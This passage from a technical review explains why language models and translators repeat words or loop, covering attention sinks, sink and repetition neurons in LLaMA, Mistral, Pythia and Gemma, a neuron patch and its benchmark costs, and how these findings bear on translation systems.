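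An earlier paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), explains how a model can return to the same word without such reinforcement. It uses a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If B follows A with probability 0.5 and A follows B with probability 0.6, the chance of going from A to B and back is 0.3. The paper gives upper limits on the average chance of repetition and attributes the problem to "high inflow" words, which are likely to follow many different words. But in a Markov model the chance of another round stays at 0.3 however many rounds there have been. For the chance to rise with each repetition, a model must take more of the earlier text into account.

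*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) revisits a remedy that merges high-inflow word pairs into single words. Merging only the pairs that were repetitive in the training data worked about as well as merging all of them, but merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. This suggests that repetition in the training data caused most of the harm attributed to high inflow.

The data cannot be the only factor. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave 17 language models pairs of random tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens as input each time. Like the one-unit network, this procedure can settle or cycle. In eight models, at least 30 per cent of the 96 starting pairs settled on a single repeating token.

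Two of the model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were trained on the same text collection, but 43 per cent of starts settled in a small Pythia model, compared with 5 per cent in a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The larger GPT-Neo models often reached a line break, as the Pythia models did, but rarely stayed there. Something other than the text or the number of parameters must explain the difference, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim to know what. The result also depends on the very short context window. When the window grew to 16 tokens, settling disappeared in four of six models tested.

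Loops remain a problem in current models. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that they are especially visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models compressed to lower numerical precision. A loop often lasts for dozens or hundreds of tokens. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), better training data and larger models had made looping less severe, but it returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Their training examples include a lot of backtracking and reconsidering, which may make these models more prone to looping. According to *LoopGuard* (2026), researchers understand how to provoke loops better than they understand why loops persist.

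Copying circuits alone would lead a decoder-only model that had just read 19 copies of "dog" to write another, but the convergence theorem implies that this cannot continue for ever. Once the vector of the last copy matches that of "dog" alone, the probability of another "dog" must be the same as after a single one, which may be low. A model that meets the theorem's assumptions may therefore repeat a word readily at first and later stop for no visible reason. The theorem doesn't give the number of copies at which this happens, and it covers only a single repeated token, so a loop made of a longer phrase could behave differently.

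### Encoders that read in both directions

Dedicated translation models usually process the source in an encoder without causal masking, so every source token can attend to every other. Information from the first token therefore has no more routes to the final vectors than information from any other token. With five tokens and three layers, information from each token has 25 routes to any given final vector.

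Barbero and colleagues also show that such a network, if it has no information about positions, preserves only the proportions of the different tokens. Each digit in "10" therefore gets the same vector as the matching digit in "1100". If the source is made up entirely of "dog", the vectors being averaged are identical, so their average is the same however many there are. The decoder would get the same information from one copy as from 19, and would have to produce the same translation.

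Google Translate's output changed with the number of copies, so its network must have had some information about length. In a recurrent encoder this can come from the running state, and in a transformer from the position numbers. A symbol marking the end of the source also helps, because its share of the attention falls as copies are added. If its attention score is 3 points above that of each "dog", its share is 95 per cent with one copy, 51.4 per cent with 19 and 50.1 per cent with 20. The change from 19 to 20 copies is small, but it could change which of two nearly tied opening words the network picks.

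The averaging step in Yona and colleagues' theorem would also work without causal masking, as long as the value vectors contained no positional information. Veličković and colleagues show that an encoder could collapse even more completely. If attention spread evenly over all tokens in one layer, every token would leave that layer with the same vector, and later layers could not tell the tokens apart. Translation transformers can avoid this because their residual connections carry each token's own vector past the attention step.

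Unlike a decoder-only language model, the decoder in a translation system has only the translation so far in its own sequence, so a long source cannot crowd it out. But if the encoder's vectors for the copies are nearly identical, the decoder cannot reliably distinguish the copies it has already translated from the rest. It could then repeat the word too often or too seldom, as Google Translate did with "he" and "buffalo".

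### Why theory does not predict the words

These results concern lost information. They don't predict what text a model will write without it, or imply that the text will be fluent. Two networks with the same architecture, one trained on sermons and the other on hotel descriptions, could lose the same information about "dog" and then produce very different sentences. *Repetitions are not all alike* reports that smaller models tend to repeat themselves when uncertain, while larger and more extensively trained ones more often invent content, but this is an observation about existing models that none of the theorems implies.

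Most of the proofs also describe what happens as the number of copies grows without limit, so they do not show whether 19 copies are enough. To find out, researchers would have to measure a particular model. One test would be to put a comma after every third "dog" in an input that produces a strange translation. If representational collapse is the cause, the commas should help, as they did with Gemma's rows of ones. But an improvement would not prove that collapse was the cause, because a list with commas also looks more like the ordinary text used to train translation systems.

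## Tracing the repeated-token failure to parts of a language model

Yona and colleagues made measurements of this kind inside several open decoder-only language models, including three generations of Meta's LLaMA and one model from the French company Mistral. They were following up a 2023 finding that asking a chatbot to repeat a word could make it diverge into unrelated text and output passages memorized from its training data. This looks much like the "dog" prophecy from Google Translate, although the chatbot was copying a word rather than translating it. The open models fail in a similar way, and Yona and colleagues linked the failure to attention sinks, which these models also form on ordinary text.

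### What an attention sink does

When nothing in the text is relevant, language models usually put most of the attention weight on the first token, which is often a start marker that the software adds before every text. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran models on 100 Wikipedia passages and measured the first token's average weight in each attention head. With the start marker in place, the average was above 0.3 in 93 per cent of heads in LLaMA-2, 98 per cent in Mistral and 99 per cent in LLaMA-3.2.

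An attention sink can let a head do almost nothing, because a large attention weight on a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. Researchers still disagree about whether sinks have other uses. *BOS Summary* (2026), which lists the proposed explanations, cites recent work arguing that a sink also carries information about the text as a whole.

### How a repeated word becomes a false first token

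LLaMA-2 has no direct signal for which token comes first, because its positional encoding only affects how tokens are compared. According to Yona and colleagues, it identifies the first token through causal masking, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The heads in the first attention layer put most of their weight on tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself.

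The layer's output for the first token therefore contains only that token's own value vector, while the output for later tokens is a mixture of value vectors. This difference is so clear that Yona and colleagues found a single neuron that perfectly separated first tokens from later ones.

After attention, each transformer layer has a second part made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from a token's internal state (the vector the model holds for it), multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the state. In LLaMA-2's second layer, two neurons respond to the marked token and add such large values that its state becomes far larger in magnitude than those of ordinary tokens. Later layers give that token most of their attention.

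Repetition interferes with the marking because a mixture of identical vectors is the same as one of them alone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simplified formula that helps to show this. Suppose every value vector has length 1, any two different tokens have vectors with cosine similarity c, and a token spreads its attention evenly over n different tokens. The expected squared length of the mixture is then

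c + (1 − c) / n.

When c = 0.5, the output has length 1 for the first token and about 0.74 for the tenth. But if the first ten tokens are all "dog", their vectors have a similarity of 1, and the tenth output also has length 1. Peng and colleagues measured the average length in a LLaMA-3.1 model given ordinary text without a start marker. It fell from 0.87 for the first token to 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 for the 65th.

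When a run of "dog" follows a prompt, the convergence theorem applies, and the output for the latest copy gradually becomes more like that of a first token. The neurons in the second layer then enlarge the copies' states, as they do the first token's, so the copies receive the high attention that normally goes to the real first token.

### Measuring the neurons and switching them off

To check this account, Yona and colleagues repeated three different words in LLaMA-2's input and measured the length of the internal state in the second layer. This length grew with the number of copies until it was close to the start marker's. Tokens from Shakespeare had much shorter states on average.

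They then looked for the neurons that added most to the start marker's state and set those neurons' output to zero. This greatly shortened the start marker's state and the states of six different tokens that they had repeated 1,200 times. They found similar neurons in the other three models.

| Model | Repetitions needed to create a sink | Layer with the neurons | Neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
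| LLaMA-1 (7 billion parameters) | 450 | Third | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 1,000 | Second | 2 |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 4,000 | Second | 2 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1,200 | Second | 2 |

This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge the states of both the first token and the repeated ones, because the researchers chose the candidate neurons by their effect on the start marker. It is weaker evidence about the model's output. Removing the neurons that add most to a state will almost certainly shrink it, but a smaller state does not guarantee that the model will repeat the word correctly.

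Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also traced the very large values in LLaMA-2 to the neurons of the second layer, and found that the model cancels them near its last layer. Together, these neurons act as an amplifier. Its output grows with the square of how closely a token's state matches one particular direction, so tripling the match multiplies the output by nine. This could make the states of repeated tokens grow slowly at first and then steeply as the run gets longer.

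### A repair and what it costs

Yona and colleagues also tried to stop repeated tokens from becoming sinks. In LLaMA-2, their patch acts on one of the two neurons. It records the neuron's value at the second token of the prompt and uses that value for every later token, including generated ones. Only the first token can then become a sink. Sample outputs suggest that this prevents divergence, but the paper gives no success rate.

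The patch depends on the second token being ordinary. If a text had no start marker and began with two copies of "dog", the second copy would be marked like the first, and the patch could spread the fault to every later token.

To see whether the patch damaged other abilities, the team tested three of the models on five standard benchmarks.

| Change in score after the patch (points) | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
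|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2, whose scores rose by 0.2 points on average. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by an average of 0.7 points, so the patch may make that model slightly worse. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model can still translate, or repeat a word when it should.

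Rejecting any prompt with a long run of one token would be a simpler defence, but it would leave the fault in place. Yona and colleagues used their analysis of the first layer to find inputs without exact repetition that activate the same neurons. Predicting these new cases is some evidence for their explanation, but they did not measure how often such inputs make a model diverge.

### Gaps in the explanation

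Some tokens created no sink in LLaMA-2 even after many repetitions, and Yona and colleagues do not know why. Of the models they studied, only LLaMA-2 had a first attention layer that worked in the way described. The other models have similar neurons in their early layers, but must identify the first token somewhat differently.

The largest gap is that they could not explain why the model outputs training text. If the copies act as sinks, later layers may get little usable information from the prompt, and the model may continue as if it were starting a new document. This fits the 2023 work's observation, as reported by Yona and colleagues, that the states of repeated tokens move towards that of the start marker. This account would explain why the text is unrelated to the prompt, but not why the model reproduces memorized passages instead of writing something new.

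One of the examples from Yona and colleagues may have a different cause. Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, responded to a repeated word with a passage about 3D printing that rephrased a web page from that data. The prompt repeated the word far fewer times than any run in the table of repetitions. Yona and colleagues do not report sink neurons for Pythia. In the repeated-token tests by Kiya and colleagues, a smaller Pythia model showed the weakest effect of the five models. Pythia-12B may therefore have diverged without forming a false sink.

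### Tests on more models

Kiya and colleagues studied attention sinks in general, but their experiments test the first step of the explanation. They took ordinary text without a start marker and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent in LLaMA-2 and from zero to 51 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen2, but only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral. Forcing self-attention in the first three layers alone produced at least 90 per cent of the full effect. Giving the first token a different position code barely weakened its sink.

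The team then gave the models 64 copies of one token, again without a start marker. In LLaMA-3.2, every copy developed a very large state, but attention was spread across them, so no single copy became a sink. Inserting one different token near the beginning brought the sink back. In LLaMA-3.2, 69 to 80 per cent of heads then put high attention on the first token, compared with 7 to 16 per cent in Mistral and almost none in Pythia.

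These results suggest that the number of repetitions needed depends on what comes before them. Sixty-four copies with nothing before them were enough to give every token a very large state, but Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands. A start marker or prompt probably accounts for much of the difference, because its influence has to fade before the copies resemble a first token.

A much shorter run can also disturb a model. Peng and colleagues repeated the first token of a text up to eight times and measured how well models predicted the ordinary text that followed. In a small LLaMA-3.2 model, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token) rose from 3.32 to 3.66, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 29 per cent. In Mistral, it fell by only about 5 per cent.

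Mistral's attention sinks seem to depend on the start marker itself. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of Mistral's heads with a sink on the first token fell from 87 to 2 per cent, while most sinks in the LLaMA models remained. They attribute this to a training method in which the model loses access to the start of a long text. Their result makes it harder to explain why 1,200 copies of an ordinary word produced a sink in Mistral. The two teams tested different versions of the model, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

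False sinks do not explain every failure on repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five small LLaMA and Qwen models that miscounted a list of identical words. The models spread their attention about as widely over that list as over one they counted correctly, and the start marker remained the main sink in both cases. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports another effect of repetitive prompts that resembles an attention sink, but does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

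The fault may also be avoidable. Sun and colleagues found that changes to a model's design or training could suppress either the very large states or the attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Kiya and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss use designs that reduce both. Results from LLaMA-2 may therefore not apply to newer models, even decoder-only ones.

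### Neurons that keep a loop going

Language models can also fail in the opposite way to divergence, by getting stuck in a loop and not stopping. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons responsible for these loops in four language models. They had each model generate 1,000 texts that fell into a loop, then compared every neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its activity over the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active after the loop began, and their activity kept rising as the repetition continued.

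These "repetition neurons" are different from the sink neurons. There are far more of them, and they are concentrated in the middle and final layers. In one analysis, Hiraoka and Inui counted the top 0.5 per cent of neurons as repetition neurons, which is nearly 1,500 in the smallest Gemma model they tested.

Switching off repetition neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. Making the repetition neurons more active caused more loops. In one example, the model finished its current sentence before it began copying earlier text, which suggests that the neurons promote copying rather than just making one word more likely. But activating random neurons also caused many loops, and most of the original loops remained when the repetition neurons were off.

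Repetition neurons may work with induction heads, the attention heads in copying circuits. Hiraoka and Inui found both concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma, but not clearly in Pythia or LLaMA. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later experiments in which repetition neurons often received signals from induction heads and amplified them.

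Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used sparse autoencoders to look for "repetition features" in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA models. They amplified features one at a time and kept those that made the output highly repetitive, so it is unsurprising that amplifying the selected features causes repetition. The more informative result is that switching them off reduced repetition, reportedly without harming the models' performance.

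Identical loops can have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* describes an experiment in which Pythia models produced the same looping text either after an ordinary human-written opening or after being shown the repeated passage twice. Some attention heads contributed to the loop in both cases, but one head that strongly promoted it in the first case worked against it in the second. Switching off that head could therefore stop the loop after an ordinary opening but strengthen it after the repeated passage.

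The training-data and copying-circuit explanations for loops also partly overlap, since the data could cause loops by shaping the circuits. Vera Zúñiga cites evidence that repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form, and that repeated training data can damage them.

### What carries over to translation

The published design of Google's translator was recurrent, and its encoder had no attention layer that could treat a repeated word as the first token. The circuit in LLaMA-2 therefore cannot have produced the prophecy in a network of that design. The small number of copies is a weaker reason to rule out the circuit. Nineteen is far below the 450 needed in LLaMA-1, but a shorter run can be enough when little or nothing comes before it, and a translator's source text may begin with the repeated word.

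Transformer translators also have attention sinks, but of a different kind. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) examines a small version of NLLB as it translates 1,000 English sentences into four African languages. It reports that the end-of-source symbol received 78 to 87 per cent of the decoder's attention to the source. The preprint gives very different figures for the same model elsewhere, so the exact share is uncertain.

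The decoder uses such a token to skip the source, and *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* found signs of this in almost every layer. Which token it uses depends on training. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021), one of five models trained from different random starting points used the final punctuation mark instead.

LLaMA-2 processes a repeated token as if it were the first token, but a translation encoder is unlikely to process a repeated word as if it were the end symbol. The encoder has no causal mask, so the first token of an ordinary sentence can attend to all the others. There is therefore no obvious reason for training to produce encoder neurons that respond when a token's output is unmixed. The decoder does have a causal mask, but it covers only the translation. If a translation fell into a loop, the repeated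 output could create false sinks in the decoder, but only after the failure had begun.

Translators built on decoder-only models are more likely to share the fault, because the source and the instructions pass through the same causal attention. *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) looked for neurons linked to repetition and to translation in such systems. It covers loops and output in the wrong language, but not fluent text unrelated to the source.

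No one appears to have published a search for Yona and colleagues' circuit in an encoder-decoder translator. NLLB's weights are public, so researchers could give it one word repeated many times, look for unusually long state vectors in the encoder, and switch off the neurons that produce them. They would then need to check whether the model still produced unrelated translations, because long vectors could appear without causing the failure.
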